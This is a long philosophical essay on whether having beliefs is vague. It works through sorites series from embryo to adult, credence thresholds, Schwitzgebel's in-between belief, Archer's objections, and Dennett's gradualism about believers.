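# Borderline believers: whether having beliefs can be vague

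## The question and the sorites argument behind it

In philosophy of mind, to believe something, such as that it is raining, is to take it to be true. Belief requires no special conviction or reflection, and most of an adult's beliefs never cross her mind on a given day. A *believer* is anything that has at least one belief. Adult humans are believers and stones are not. People are less sure about newborn babies, fish and some machines, and philosophers disagree about what sort of uncertainty this is. Perhaps each of these things either has beliefs or lacks them, and we have yet to find out which. Or perhaps having beliefs is vague, as being bald is, and some of these things are borderline cases.

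The difficulty comes out when one connects two clear cases by a series. Take a woman on her thirtieth birthday and follow her life backwards, one second at a time. The series begins with the woman, goes on to the same human being one second earlier, and continues through her schooldays, her infancy and the months before her birth until it reaches a single fertilised cell. That makes roughly 970 million cases. The woman has beliefs about her job and her bus route, and the cell has none. Yet no examination would find much difference between any case and its neighbour, and it is hard to see how one second of growth could turn a creature with no beliefs at all into a creature with some. (A line of ancestors reaching back to the first single-celled organisms would serve as well.)

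People pick up some beliefs in an instant, for example by glancing out of a window. But they can already see, remember and draw conclusions, and they developed those abilities slowly. Philosophers dispute whether a creature's first belief could arrive so suddenly.

### The argument in two forms

A *sorites argument* moves from a clear case to an absurd conclusion through many steps, each too small to seem to matter. The name comes from the Greek *soros*, "heap". Historians usually credit the first version to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, and it concerned the number of grains that make a heap. To build one for belief, number the cases from 1 (the woman) to N (the cell). Step by step, the argument runs:

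1. Case 1 has beliefs.
2. If case 1 has beliefs, so does case 2.
3. If case 2 has beliefs, so does case 3.
4. And so on, up to: if case N − 1 has beliefs, so does case N.
5. Therefore case N has beliefs.

The only rule of inference here is modus ponens (from "P" and "if P, then Q", infer "Q"), which is about as secure as any rule in logic. A single general statement can replace the 970 million conditionals:

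1. Case 1 has beliefs.
2. For every n from 1 to N − 1, if case n has beliefs, so does case n + 1.
3. Therefore every case in the series has beliefs.

If B(n) stands for "case n has beliefs", the premises are B(1) and ∀n (B(n) → B(n + 1)), and the conclusion is ∀n B(n). Mathematical induction uses the same pattern to prove things about all the whole numbers. Line 2, the *tolerance premise*, is the general claim that a very small difference never changes whether the word applies.

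The argument also works in reverse. It starts from the cell, which has no beliefs, and adds one second at a time. If case n + 1 has no beliefs, neither does case n, so after enough steps the woman has none either. This needs no new assumption, because "if case n has beliefs, so does case n + 1" and "if case n + 1 has no beliefs, neither does case n" are contrapositives, which are equivalent in standard logic. Anyone who accepts the tolerance premise can therefore reach either absurd conclusion, depending on where they start. It cannot all be true that the woman has beliefs, that the cell has none, and that one second never makes the difference.

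The obvious way out is to reject the tolerance premise, and there is an independent reason to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports the logician George Boolos's observation that such premises entail absurd conditionals as well as harmless ones. Here, the premise entails that if the thirty-year-old has beliefs, so does the fertilised egg. But if the woman has beliefs and the egg does not, then, counting back from the woman, there must be a first case without beliefs, immediately preceded by a case with some. In symbols, ∃n (B(n) ∧ ¬B(n + 1)). It seems, then, that somewhere in the series there is a human being with beliefs who had none one second earlier. People who understand the word "belief" perfectly well seem both obliged to draw a line and forbidden to draw one.

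According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the word must be true of one end of the series and false of the other, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the cases must lie along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. For "tall" that dimension is height. For belief, age is only a stand-in for that dimension, since being a certain age doesn't in itself give anyone beliefs. Age orders the cases so that whatever does matter, such as what the creature can learn, remember and do, changes very little between neighbours. Whether what matters is one quantity or many is controversial.

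Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, constructs a related sorites for a single belief. If someone's confidence in a proposition falls by minute steps, it seems that whenever one state in the series counts as a belief, so does the next. She thinks this paradox is on a par with those for "heap", "red" and "tall", and so is no special objection to the idea that belief is vague. The same is true of the series that starts with the woman, which raises a familiar problem for the word "believer" but leaves open how to respond to it.

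### Four possible answers

In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) sets out four options for consciousness and argues that exactly one must be right. The same options apply to belief with small changes.

- Nothing has beliefs, the woman included. Philosophers who take this position are eliminativists. Paul Churchland and others have argued that belief belongs to a folk theory of the mind, which a mature science will discard as chemistry discarded phlogiston. Their reasons do not come from the sorites, though Peter Unger did once use sorites arguments to conclude that there are no ordinary things such as heaps.
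- Everything in the series has beliefs, down to the fertilised egg. The counterpart for consciousness is panpsychism, the view that literally everything is conscious.
- There is a sharp boundary. One case is the last with beliefs, and its neighbour has none.
- There are borderline cases, of which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that they have beliefs.

Schwitzgebel points out that the two extreme views may not avoid the choice between a sharp boundary and borderline cases. Someone who denies that consciousness exists will probably still want a word for whatever distinguishes a waking person from a stone, and one can ask whether that word has a sharp boundary. A similar question arises for an eliminativist about belief. If a better scientific notion replaces belief, and that notion is true of the woman and false of the cell, the sorites argument can be repeated for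 it along the same series.

### What a borderline case is

A *borderline case* is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and where more information about the case would not settle the matter. This last condition separates borderline cases from ordinary ignorance. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, imagines a group of male students whose heights we have carefully measured, and asks which of them meet the height requirement for the basketball team. The requirement is an exact figure that we haven't been told, and we could sort the students if we learned it. But if the question is which students are tall, we still cannot say for some of them, even though we already have all the measurements.

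Much of the doubt about whether a trout has beliefs is like the doubt in the basketball example, because we do not know enough about what trout remember or expect. For the trout to be a borderline believer, the doubt would have to remain even if we knew everything about its brain, its history and what it would do in any situation. Ignorance is easy to mistake for vagueness. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs to their end, even though the question sounds as if it has no answer. Calling a case borderline too soon can stop an inquiry that would have succeeded.

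The definition does not explain why further information would not help. Defenders of the sharp-boundary answer can agree that there are borderline cases in this sense, and hold that the boundary lies somewhere among them, where nobody can find it. Schwitzgebel's indeterminacy option is the stronger claim that there is no hidden fact to find, though he accepts that philosophers who reject indeterminacy would have to translate his argument into their own terms. The main theories of vagueness disagree about the reason. Some posit an undiscoverable boundary, and others posit many admissible boundaries or degrees of truth.

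Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Child" can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a young human being, and a speaker can say which she means. "Believe" can be unclear in a similar way. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) observe in *Belief* that "I believe that" sometimes signals a faith-like conviction and sometimes the speaker's uncertainty. Specifying that "believe" means taking something to be true clears this up, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about the woman's earlier stages. A speaker could stipulate that "believer" applies to humans over the age of one, but she would then be using the word in a new sense, and the old question would remain.

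Finally, the content of a belief can be vague even when it is clear that the person holds the belief. A witness who says "he is tallish" may have no doubt about it. "Tallish" is vague, but the witness definitely holds the belief. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, mention a different way in which content can cause trouble. Someone notices a few drops of water falling and does not know whether to count that as rain. It may then be unclear whether this person believes that it is raining, but only because "rain" is vague. Neither example suggests that the person is a borderline believer.

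It can be vague whether a case is borderline, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. Twilight, for example, lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins, so some moments are neither clearly day nor clearly twilight. Suppose that the woman was a borderline believer at some point in her infancy. Naming the second at which she became a clear believer seems no easier than naming the second at which her beliefs began. A theory that divides the series neatly into believers, borderline cases and non-believers therefore replaces one sharp boundary with two. Mahtani records this complaint against several accounts of vagueness. Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and point out that nobody in ordinary life talks about borderline borderline cases. Its defenders reply that such phrases are confusing to use but meaningful.

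### What having a belief might consist in

How far back in the woman's life beliefs go depends on what it takes to have one. Three accounts are prominent.

On *dispositional* accounts, to believe something is to be prone to act, think and feel in a certain range of ways. Gilbert Ryle's 1949 example was the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this tells other people so, objects when they deny it, skates warily, shudders, and dwells on possible disasters. Schwitzgebel defends a later version of this view in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, which includes feelings and trains of thought as well as outward behaviour. The list of dispositions is long, and a creature can have some of them without the rest. Schwitzgebel infers in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that there is something like a continuum from having all the dispositions to having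 none.

On *representational* accounts, to believe that snails have shells is to have a stored representation with that content, perhaps a sentence in an inner code or something more like a map, and to use it in the way characteristic of belief, for example as a premise in reasoning or in working out how to get what one wants. Philosophers often picture the representation as a sentence in a "belief box", and because a sentence is either in a box or out of it, belief can seem all or nothing. Schwitzgebel blames the metaphor, since a stored item can play part of the role of a belief without playing all of it. Representationalists need not accept that every apparent borderline case is one. Moore and Botterill argue, for instance, that a half-forgotten name may still be stored and merely hard to retrieve.

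The machinery a creature needs in order to have any beliefs also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Fred Dretske's view that a creature has beliefs only if it has an integrated set of systems for tracking the world, partly acquired by learning and ready to guide behaviour. This excludes certain marine bacteria, which steer by internal magnets but do not learn by association. Dretske thought that any dispute over exactly how rich the set must be was about terminology.

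On *interpretationist* accounts, a system has beliefs if an observer can best make sense of its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Suppose a woman boards up her windows, lays in supplies and makes certain telephone calls. Physics will not readily reveal what these actions have in common, but the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains them all. Daniel Dennett holds that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in patterns that such ascriptions capture with relative simplicity and fair accuracy. Simplicity and accuracy both come in degrees. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, also accept that two conflicting interpretations may fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct.

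Which things count as believers depends on the account of belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that in much of the older literature, thermostats and chess-playing computers counted as believers only on a sufficiently dispositional view. They add that large language models might qualify under a wider range of theories if they represent things in complex enough ways.

Belief could rest on something graded without being vague. Schwitzgebel's illustrations for the case of consciousness include both vague and sharp properties. Baldness depends on the number and thickness of a person's hairs and has no exact edge, while a number can be as close to four as one likes without being exactly four. He also considers, but rejects, the idea that consciousness might begin as ice does, when steadily cooling water reaches its freezing point. Someone could make the same claim about belief, that memory, learning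 and the rest build up gradually and the first belief appears at a definite moment.

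## Being unsure, half-believing and being half a believer

Someone may be half sure that it will rain. She may half believe it, if she says it will rain but leaves her umbrella at home. A baby may be a borderline believer, and an onlooker may be unsure whether the baby has any beliefs. Each of these four things can change while the other three stay the same.

- *A believer's credence*, meaning her degree of confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. A woman reads the forecast and her credence in rain falls from 0.5 to 0.4. At neither figure does she believe that it will rain, and she is as clear a believer as ever.
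- *How far a state counts as believing something.* A man learns that his local buses no longer take cash. Whenever anyone asks, he is certain of it, yet for a fortnight he goes on feeling for coins at the bus stop and planning trips to the cash machine. Then the habits die away. His certainty never changed, but some philosophers would say that at first he only half believed it.
- *How far something is a believer at all.* Suppose that during its first year a baby grows from a borderline believer into a clear one. It has no attitude to interest rates at any point in the year. An observer who knows only that the baby is under one has no reason to become more or less confident that it has beliefs.
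- *Our confidence that something is a believer.* A biologist reads about a new experiment on memory in trout and becomes surer that trout have beliefs. The trout are just as they were.

Someone who clearly has beliefs can normally have a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. That credence is an attitude to rain, so having it requires some grasp of what rain is. *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, a paper on reasoning, distinguishes suspending judgement from having no attitude. A child who lacks the concepts in Fermat's last theorem does not believe it, reject it or suspend judgement about it. An adult in London who has never wondered whether Shenzhen has more than thirteen bicycles differs from the child, because she will take some attitude as soon as she hears the question. A borderline believer may have nothing like doubt. For example, it may be unclear whether a baby believes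 that a toy is there, even though she reaches for it without hesitating.

It is easy to confuse being unsure whether a creature has beliefs with the creature being a borderline case. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 that trout have beliefs because they lack evidence, or because they think trout are borderline cases. Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, notes that philosophers have used credences to model both kinds of uncertainty, and asks whether a theory of vagueness can explain how the two fit together.

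### Belief as high credence

The simplest proposal about how credence relates to belief is the *threshold view*, on which a person S believes a proposition p if and only if c(p) ≥ t, where c(p) is S's credence in p and t is the threshold. This view is about what belief is, whether or not the believer is rational. Keefe distinguishes it from the "Lockean thesis", the claim that it is rational to believe p just when it is rational to have a credence in p above the threshold.

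An obvious objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Why should belief begin at 0.75 and not at 0.749? The philosopher Roger Clarke argued in 2013 that only a threshold of 1 avoids this objection, because having no doubt differs in kind from having some. Two well-known puzzles seem to support him.

One concerns a fair lottery with N tickets and one winner. Your credence that your ticket will lose should be 1 − 1/N. Clarke thinks you may fail to believe that it will lose however many tickets there are. But a large enough lottery will put your credence above any threshold below 1. For a threshold of 0.99, 101 tickets are enough.

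In the other puzzle, an author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that she has probably made a mistake somewhere. Suppose the book contains 300 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. Her credence that they are all true should be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so she should be about 95 per cent confident that at least one is false. With a threshold of 0.9, she believes each claim and also believes that they are not all true. If belief required credence 1, she could not rationally be in this position, because her credence that all the claims were true would also have to be 1.

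Keefe rejects the view that belief is certainty because it would leave people with almost no beliefs. She is confident that Bern is in Switzerland, but not certain, because she can imagine a far-fetched conspiracy deceiving her about it. People ascribe beliefs to one another even though they know nobody is certain, and it would be hard to explain why this is so useful if most of these ascriptions were false. They also act on their beliefs and reason from them without being certain.

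Keefe considers two ways of defending the certainty view. Dylan Dodd argues that believing something means representing it as true, which leaves no room for its being false. A map that puts Amsterdam to the east of Paris does not leave open that Amsterdam lies to the west. Keefe replies that this is true of what the map depicts, but does not settle how far anyone trusts the map. Someone might draw a map just to try out a hypothesis.

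Clarke instead makes credence depend on context. In a relaxed conversation people ignore remote possibilities, so they can have credence 1 that Bern is in Switzerland, but their credence drops when someone brings up the conspiracy. This would let people keep most of their ordinary beliefs, but Keefe asks which possibilities a person counts as taking seriously. They must include some that she considers only implicitly, because she consciously thinks about too few at any moment, and these shade off into possibilities that would never cross her mind. The line around credence 1 is then itself vague or arbitrary, which is a serious problem for Clarke because precision was a large part of the view's appeal. Keefe adds that an optimist and a pessimist may have the same possibilities in mind and still differ in confidence.

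Keefe herself holds that the threshold for belief is vague. Critics can object that any place for a blurred boundary is as arbitrary as an exact figure, but the same is true of "tall", and nobody concludes that only people of the greatest possible height are tall. Keefe's example is Bruno, who is tall at six foot nine although some people are taller. She leaves the sorites argument about confidence to general theories of vagueness.

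*Vague beliefs and reasoning* (Keefe, 2026) argues that recognising vague beliefs can help to explain how people ought to reason. The vague threshold does not solve the preface puzzle, however, and Keefe responds by giving up the principle that it is always rational to believe what follows logically from one's beliefs. The preface's author may then believe each of her claims without believing all of them taken together. Keefe compares this to a sorites series, in which a few steps do no harm but many lead to absurdity. Giving up the principle is a real drawback, because combining beliefs and drawing a conclusion is a large part of ordinary reasoning, and Keefe admits that she has only begun to explain when it is safe.

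A vague threshold for belief produces borderline beliefs, but it does not obviously produce borderline believers. Someone whose confidence in one proposition gradually falls still has thousands of other beliefs. A creature whose credences obeyed the laws of probability would have credence 1 in every logical truth, such as that it is either raining or not, so it would be a believer wherever the threshold lay. Real creatures' credences do not fully obey these laws, but low confidence in a proposition usually goes with high confidence in its negation, so it is hard to see how a creature could have a full set of credences with none of them clearly high. If "believer" is vague on the threshold view, the most likely reason is that it can be vague whether a creature has credences at all.

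Other accounts drop the numerical threshold. *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs* describes one by Ross and Schroeder, on which believing something partly consists in tending to treat it as true in one's reasoning whenever it is relevant, although circumstances can override the tendency. Belief can still be vague on this account, because the tendency can be weak or appear only on some occasions.

### In-between belief

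Keefe doubts that confidence is the only thing that can make a belief borderline, partly because of cases, made familiar by Schwitzgebel, in which someone slowly forgets a name. Whether some grains form a heap depends on their arrangement as well as their number, and belief may likewise have several dimensions. The confidence required for belief may also rise when more is at stake.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, describes gradually forgetting the surname of his college roommate's best friend, whom he calls Guericke. In college he could recall the name easily. Later he could only have picked it out from similar names, and he became less and less reliable at that until he had forgotten the name entirely. He thinks there was no precise moment at which he stopped believing that this was the man's name. Falling confidence is a poor description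 of this change, because for much of the time he had no name in mind to be confident about.

Schwitzgebel uses the term *in-between belief* for cases where it is not quite right to say either that someone believes a proposition or that they do not. Such cases can come from forgetting, or from conflict between what people sincerely say and what they do. He describes a white philosophy professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. In two other examples, Kaipeng accepts the Stoic arguments that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield, and Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work has closed but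 drives towards it on each of the next two mornings.

Schwitzgebel thinks a careful description of such people should say what they are prone to do, feel and conclude in different circumstances, without adding a plain yes or no about belief. He compares Juliet to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. Sometimes a plain answer is good enough. If someone wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality. It would be more useful to tell a black student who is considering her class that she doesn't believe in it.

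He accepts that some mismatches have an excuse. A skater who knows the ice is thin may fail to warn the others because he can't see them, and this is no reason to deny that the skater believes it is thin. But if every mismatch had an excuse, one could ascribe any belief to anybody. So some people must have only part of the pattern that goes with a belief, and he sees no sharp boundary between having enough of it and having too little.

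Moore and Botterill reply that these cases have little in common and that the representational account can explain each one. They use Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between failing to store something and failing to access it. The half-forgotten name is still stored, as a successful prompt would show. Ben may have failed to access his new belief and acted out of habit, or an old belief that the bridge is open may still have been guiding him. Juliet believes what she says, but an informational state she is not conscious of produces her other reactions.

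This explains well why a name might come back, but it does not show that belief has a sharp boundary. Eventually no prompt will bring the name back, and its physical trace in the brain could decay as gradually as the ability to recall it. Schwitzgebel doubts that it makes sense to speak of a half-stored representation. If it does make sense, the representational account also has borderline cases.

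### Whether credences can explain the in-between cases

Rowbottom's *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* (2007) responds to an earlier set of Schwitzgebel's examples, which also began with a forgotten name. Rowbottom objects that even as a student Schwitzgebel could not have remembered the name when blind drunk, and that if remembering something only in some circumstances makes a belief in-between, then every belief is in-between. Schwitzgebel can answer that drunkenness, like the skater's poor view, excuses the failure, but forty years of forgetting does not.

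Another example is Roshini, a teacher who always lists the low prime numbers correctly but often gives her class a definition of "prime" that includes the number 1. Rowbottom thinks she simply has inconsistent beliefs, as brilliant people sometimes do.

Rowbottom's main proposal concerns Antonio, who feels sure in church that a divine force guides the world and equally sure at other times that none does. Rowbottom first questions whether these feelings are evidence of belief. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that people have hardly any feeling about the things they take for granted, and he proposed to measure credence by the bets someone would accept. But if Antonio's bets also change with the occasion, then his credence depends on his circumstances. If p is the claim that a divine force guides the world, and D(p, B) is his degree of belief in p given background B, he might have D(p, B) =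 0 on a weekday and D(p, B₁) = 1 in church. Rowbottom suggests that being in between may just be having a credence that is highly sensitive to context.

Schwitzgebel asks what this implies about Juliet while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. She has some overall attitude even then, and the proposal seems to give no account of it. Rowbottom could fairly answer that a list of the credences Juliet would have in various circumstances is true of her all the time, just as a list of her dispositions is.

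A conflict that occurs at a single moment is harder to deal with. Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet grading an essay in which a black student defends intellectual equality. She undervalues the essay while agreeing with its conclusion, so a single figure for her credence at that moment would leave something out. Ben's case raises a different difficulty. If a passenger invited him to bet that the bridge was open, the invitation would probably remind him of the email, and he would refuse. Measured by bets, his credence that the bridge is closed is close to 1 even as he drives towards it.

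Rowbottom also attacks the dispositional account directly. Suppose a skater privately shudders at the thin ice and skates warily, but tells nobody and objects to nothing the others say about it. He may be a nasty prankster who is certain the ice is thin and would love to see somebody fall through. His dispositions would then be mixed even though his belief is not. The case shows that counting dispositions is not enough. Schwitzgebel has to appeal to excuses to deal with it, and he offers only a rough rule for when an excuse is legitimate.

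None of this makes belief sharp. Rowbottom says he has no fundamental objection to in-between states and is disputing how to explain them. If an in-between believer is someone whose credence changes greatly with context, there is still no exact amount of change at which a belief stops being full.

### Archer's argument that "believes" is not vague

In *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*, Archer (2018) denies that belief has borderline cases. She begins with a case like Juliet's, in which someone sincerely claims that something is true but in various other ways behaves as if she believed the opposite. On Archer's reading, nothing about this person's belief is indeterminate. The person believes exactly what she says, and she also has an implicit attitude that conflicts with that belief.

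Some simpler cases do seem to work like this. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes a visitor to a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon who knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says it will hold her, but trembles and hurries across. Schwitzgebel agrees that the frightened person in a similar example believes the glass is safe.

Some support also exists for keeping implicit biases separate from beliefs. *Biased by our imaginings* cites an analysis of many studies using the Implicit Association Test, which measures biases in how people pair faces or groups with positive and negative words. The correlation between these implicit attitudes and the attitudes people professed was only 0.24. Also, if biases were beliefs, a person whose bias conflicts with her stated view would have contradictory beliefs, which many find incoherent. The paper does not present this objection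 as decisive.

Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet differs from the visitor on the bridge because her bias also shapes her judgements. She concludes that an applicant is slow or an essay is weak, and those are opinions, unlike the visitor's trembling. He also denies that there is a sharp line between reasoned belief and automatic response. Habits do respond to evidence, since someone who starts parking in a new place soon heads there without thinking, while people often keep their considered political opinions despite evidence against them. *A Patchier Picture Still* examines a proposal to separate implicit attitudes from beliefs by how they respond to evidence and affect other attitudes. It rejects a difference in kind but finds some support for a difference of degree. If the difference is one of degree, there could be states between an implicit attitude and a belief, and Archer's division of Juliet's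 mind would have borderline cases too.

Archer has another argument, which does not depend on any particular case. Beliefs help to explain behaviour, she points out, but they are also what a person takes to be true. She thinks this is clear from how people decide whether to believe something, and from how they find out by introspection whether they believe it. To decide whether to believe that the races are equally intelligent, for example, Juliet looks at the evidence about intelligence and ignores her own habits. Once she has concluded that they are equal, she seems to have nothing further to decide. If she then asks herself whether she believes it, the natural answer is a simple yes, whereas "I half believe it" sounds like a remark by an outside observer.

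This is a strong point about questions that someone has considered and answered. But the rest of a person's mind may not match their sincere answer, which is why Schwitzgebel separates judging from believing. He says, for example, that family matters more to him than work, but he leaves home early, comes back late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. His wife asks whether he really believes what he says, and the best answer he can find is "kind of". So people do sometimes give in-between answers about themselves. Archer might respond that Schwitzgebel does believe it and is admitting that he fails to live up to it.

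Deliberation also often ends without settling the question. Beddor argues in *Unsettled Belief* that people commonly ascribe beliefs that are not settled. A woman may say that she believes the shop is open but had better ring to check. This shows only that belief can fall short of certainty. But if her confidence drops gradually, at some stage she will hesitate to say that she believes it, and introspection may not give her an exact cut-off. Similarly, an old man trying to recall a half-forgotten name may ask himself whether he believes it was Guericke and find that he has no clear answer.

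A choice between two options also doesn't guarantee a sharp boundary between them. A man deciding whether to grow a beard has two options, but "beard" is a vague word. Archer could object that deciding to grow a beard doesn't give him one, whereas someone who concludes that it is raining thereby takes it to be true. The comparison doesn't remove that difference, but it shows that she can't rely on the yes-or-no form of the question alone.

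### Creatures that do not deliberate

If Archer is right about every creature and every proposition, then the woman and each of her earlier stages would definitely have or definitely lack each particular belief. Each stage would therefore definitely be or definitely not be a believer, and the series would contain a sharp boundary between the two.

Schwitzgebel's cases do not establish the opposite. Juliet is in between on one question, but she has countless clear beliefs, so she is a clear believer. A borderline believer would have to be unclear in a more general way, with no belief that it clearly has and at least one that it does not clearly lack. (Even that may not be enough, since some theories of vagueness allow a creature that determinately has beliefs although no particular belief is determinate.)

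Archer's argument probably does not apply to babies and trout, because they do not ask themselves what to believe, and introspecting on whether they believe something would require a concept of belief. If a creature can have beliefs without deliberating, facts about deliberation do not settle whether its beliefs have sharp boundaries. If beliefs require deliberation, then babies and trout have none, which is hard to accept. A series of the woman's earlier stages would also raise the same puzzle about when she began to deliberate, since children learn to weigh reasons gradually.

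Some philosophers already separate two kinds of belief. Keith Frankish calls the states behind automatic action "basic beliefs" and thinks they derive from structures that humans share with other animals. He reserves "superbelief" for the attitude that people show in conscious, controlled thought. Archer's argument suits superbelief much better than basic belief. She could widen it by saying that a dog barking up at a cat also takes it to be true that the cat is in the tree. But the dog has not deliberated, so her case would then rest entirely on the idea of taking something to be true. Whether an animal can be a borderline case of doing that is the question in dispute.

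## The gradualist argument from evolution and child development

Every human believer developed through a long series of small changes from something that had no beliefs, and so did the human species. This is gradualists' main reason for thinking that having beliefs is vague. They hold that beliefs arise by degrees, so some creatures along the way are borderline believers.

### A series of days and a series of mothers

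We can trace the thirty-year-old woman's life back one day at a time, to an embryo a few days old. This gives about 11,200 cases, all stages of the same human being. A day is a much longer step than a second, but it is easier to judge, because parents know how little a baby usually changes from one day to the next.

The evolutionary series goes from the woman to her mother, her mother's mother and so on, back to a single-celled organism that lived more than three billion years ago. Even if her single-celled ancestors had reproduced only once a year, there would be over two billion of them. A fair comparison takes each ancestor at the most capable time of her life. Otherwise a newborn daughter would seem to have lost nearly all her mother's abilities.

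In both series each case closely resembles the next, but this alone does not rule out a sharp boundary. Humans normally have 46 chromosomes and the other great apes have 48, because two chromosomes fused in one of our ancestors. The number of chromosomes cannot change by less than one, so some daughter in the line had a different number from her mother, although an observer would not have noticed. Similarly, the woman became old enough to vote on a particular day, although she was hardly different the day before.

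The gradualist therefore needs a further premise, that belief depends on capacities that change gradually. In full, and running forwards from the cell or the embryo, the argument is:

1. The series begins with a case that clearly has no beliefs and ends with one that clearly has some.
2. Whether something has beliefs depends on certain capacities, such as how it learns, remembers, draws conclusions and adjusts its behaviour.
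3. These capacities change only very slightly from one case to the next.
4. A very slight change in these capacities never turns something that clearly has no beliefs into something that clearly has some.
5. Therefore some cases in the series neither clearly have beliefs nor clearly lack them.

The reasoning is valid. If every case were clear, some clear non-believer would come immediately before a clear believer, and premise 4 rules that out. Premise 4 is weaker than the tolerance premise. It rules out a jump from clear non-believer to clear believer but allows the word "believer" to come to apply gradually, so it does not imply that cells have beliefs.

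The argument fails without premise 2. If having beliefs depended on a chromosome count, or on a soul that arrived at a particular moment, there would be a first believer however gradually memory and learning developed. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, held a view of this kind. Andrews and Radenovic recount in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief* that he thought a superior being must have given humans their higher mental powers.

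### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett's interpretationist test for belief is whether ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing helps predict what it will do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that this works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals most of the time, and to some extent on fish, spiders, clams and thermostats. Dennett thinks that nobody could fully separate the things that really have beliefs from those that people merely find it handy to treat as if they did, except by decree. He does exclude some objects, such as a lectern. It behaves just as if it wanted to stay where it is, but everyone already knew that it would stay put, so treating it as an agent yields no new predictions.

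Dennett gets from a thermostat to something like a person by improving the thermostat bit by bit. The simple device has a state that one might describe as the belief that the room is too cold. But the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties that state to temperature. Dennett then gives the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room, and its states are more definitely about heat and about that room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world around it. He sees the difference between the thermostat and a human being as one of degree,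 though an enormous one.

This series does not involve ancestors, so it would survive the discovery that evolution sometimes makes leaps. But it does depend on Dennett's view of belief. Someone who thinks that only conscious things have beliefs could say that he has improved the thermostat's performance without bringing it any closer to believing anything. (Whether consciousness could itself arrive by degrees is a separate dispute.)

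Some philosophers object that human thoughts differ in kind from a machine's states, because thoughts are about things in their own right, whereas a machine's states are about things only because of how people use the machine. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, answers with a vending machine that enters a certain state whenever it accepts an American quarter. Suppose its owners ship it to Panama, having chosen it to accept a local coin of the same weight and size. The same state now registers Panamanian money, although nothing inside the machine has changed. If it is unclear which job the machine has, Dennett sees no deeper fact about what the state means. He thinks this is also true of people, because natural selection designed them much as engineers designed the machine.

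Dretske tried to draw a firmer line by proposing that a state gets a meaning of its own through learning. Jerry Fodor objected, and Dennett agrees, that this requires a sharp boundary between the learning period and the time afterwards, and that any such boundary would be arbitrary. But Dretske's idea could survive without that boundary if a creature's states acquired their meaning gradually as it learned.

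In the 2012 article *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett uses the word "sorta" for intermediate cases. A computer's processor sorta understands addition because it reliably adds when a program calls for it, though it does not really understand. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor". There were sorta mammals before there were mammals, and Dennett sees no principled line between the two. He defends this way of talking as useful for explanation. Scientists can explain an intelligent system by parts that do simpler versions of the same work, and explain those by simpler parts still, until they reach parts with no intelligence at all. He argues that if nothing could approximate believing, it would be a mystery how material parts could make up a believer.

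Dennett's texts do not agree about where the in-between cases are. In 1981 he called anything that his strategy predicts well a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", which suggests that a very simple creature has a few thin beliefs, not that it half has beliefs. By 2012 he said that even bacteria have "sorta beliefs". His later book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* is stricter about comprehension. According to Clatterbuck's *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), he argues in that book that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if mere competence would explain its behavior, and he concludes that only humans genuinely comprehend. None of these views requires a sharp boundary, but the differences between them matter a good deal to what we should say about an animal such as a trout.

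*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, offers a principled reason for treating animals and thermostats differently. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. In each of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so we can explain everything it does without mentioning belief. This is a good reason to doubt that thermostats have beliefs, but it does not draw a sharp line between believers and non-believers, since a creature may have two, five or fifty ways of getting food.

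### McCarthy on approximate theories

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, commented on Dennett's essay two years before it appeared in print. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy (1979) complains of a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a definition of belief good enough to settle, for every possible state of the world, whether somebody believes something. He thinks no such definition is available, because belief has meaning only within approximate theories. Beyond the limits of these theories people have to improvise, since the common understanding of the word does not determine a unique way to extend it. There may even be no way to do so, and some people wrongly conclude from this that the word is meaningless in ordinary use too.

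The everyday theory that explains why a woman took her umbrella works very well for adults but not at all for fertilised eggs. If McCarthy is right, the theory will give no definite answer about whether some creatures in between have beliefs. One can accept this without accepting Dennett's test for belief.

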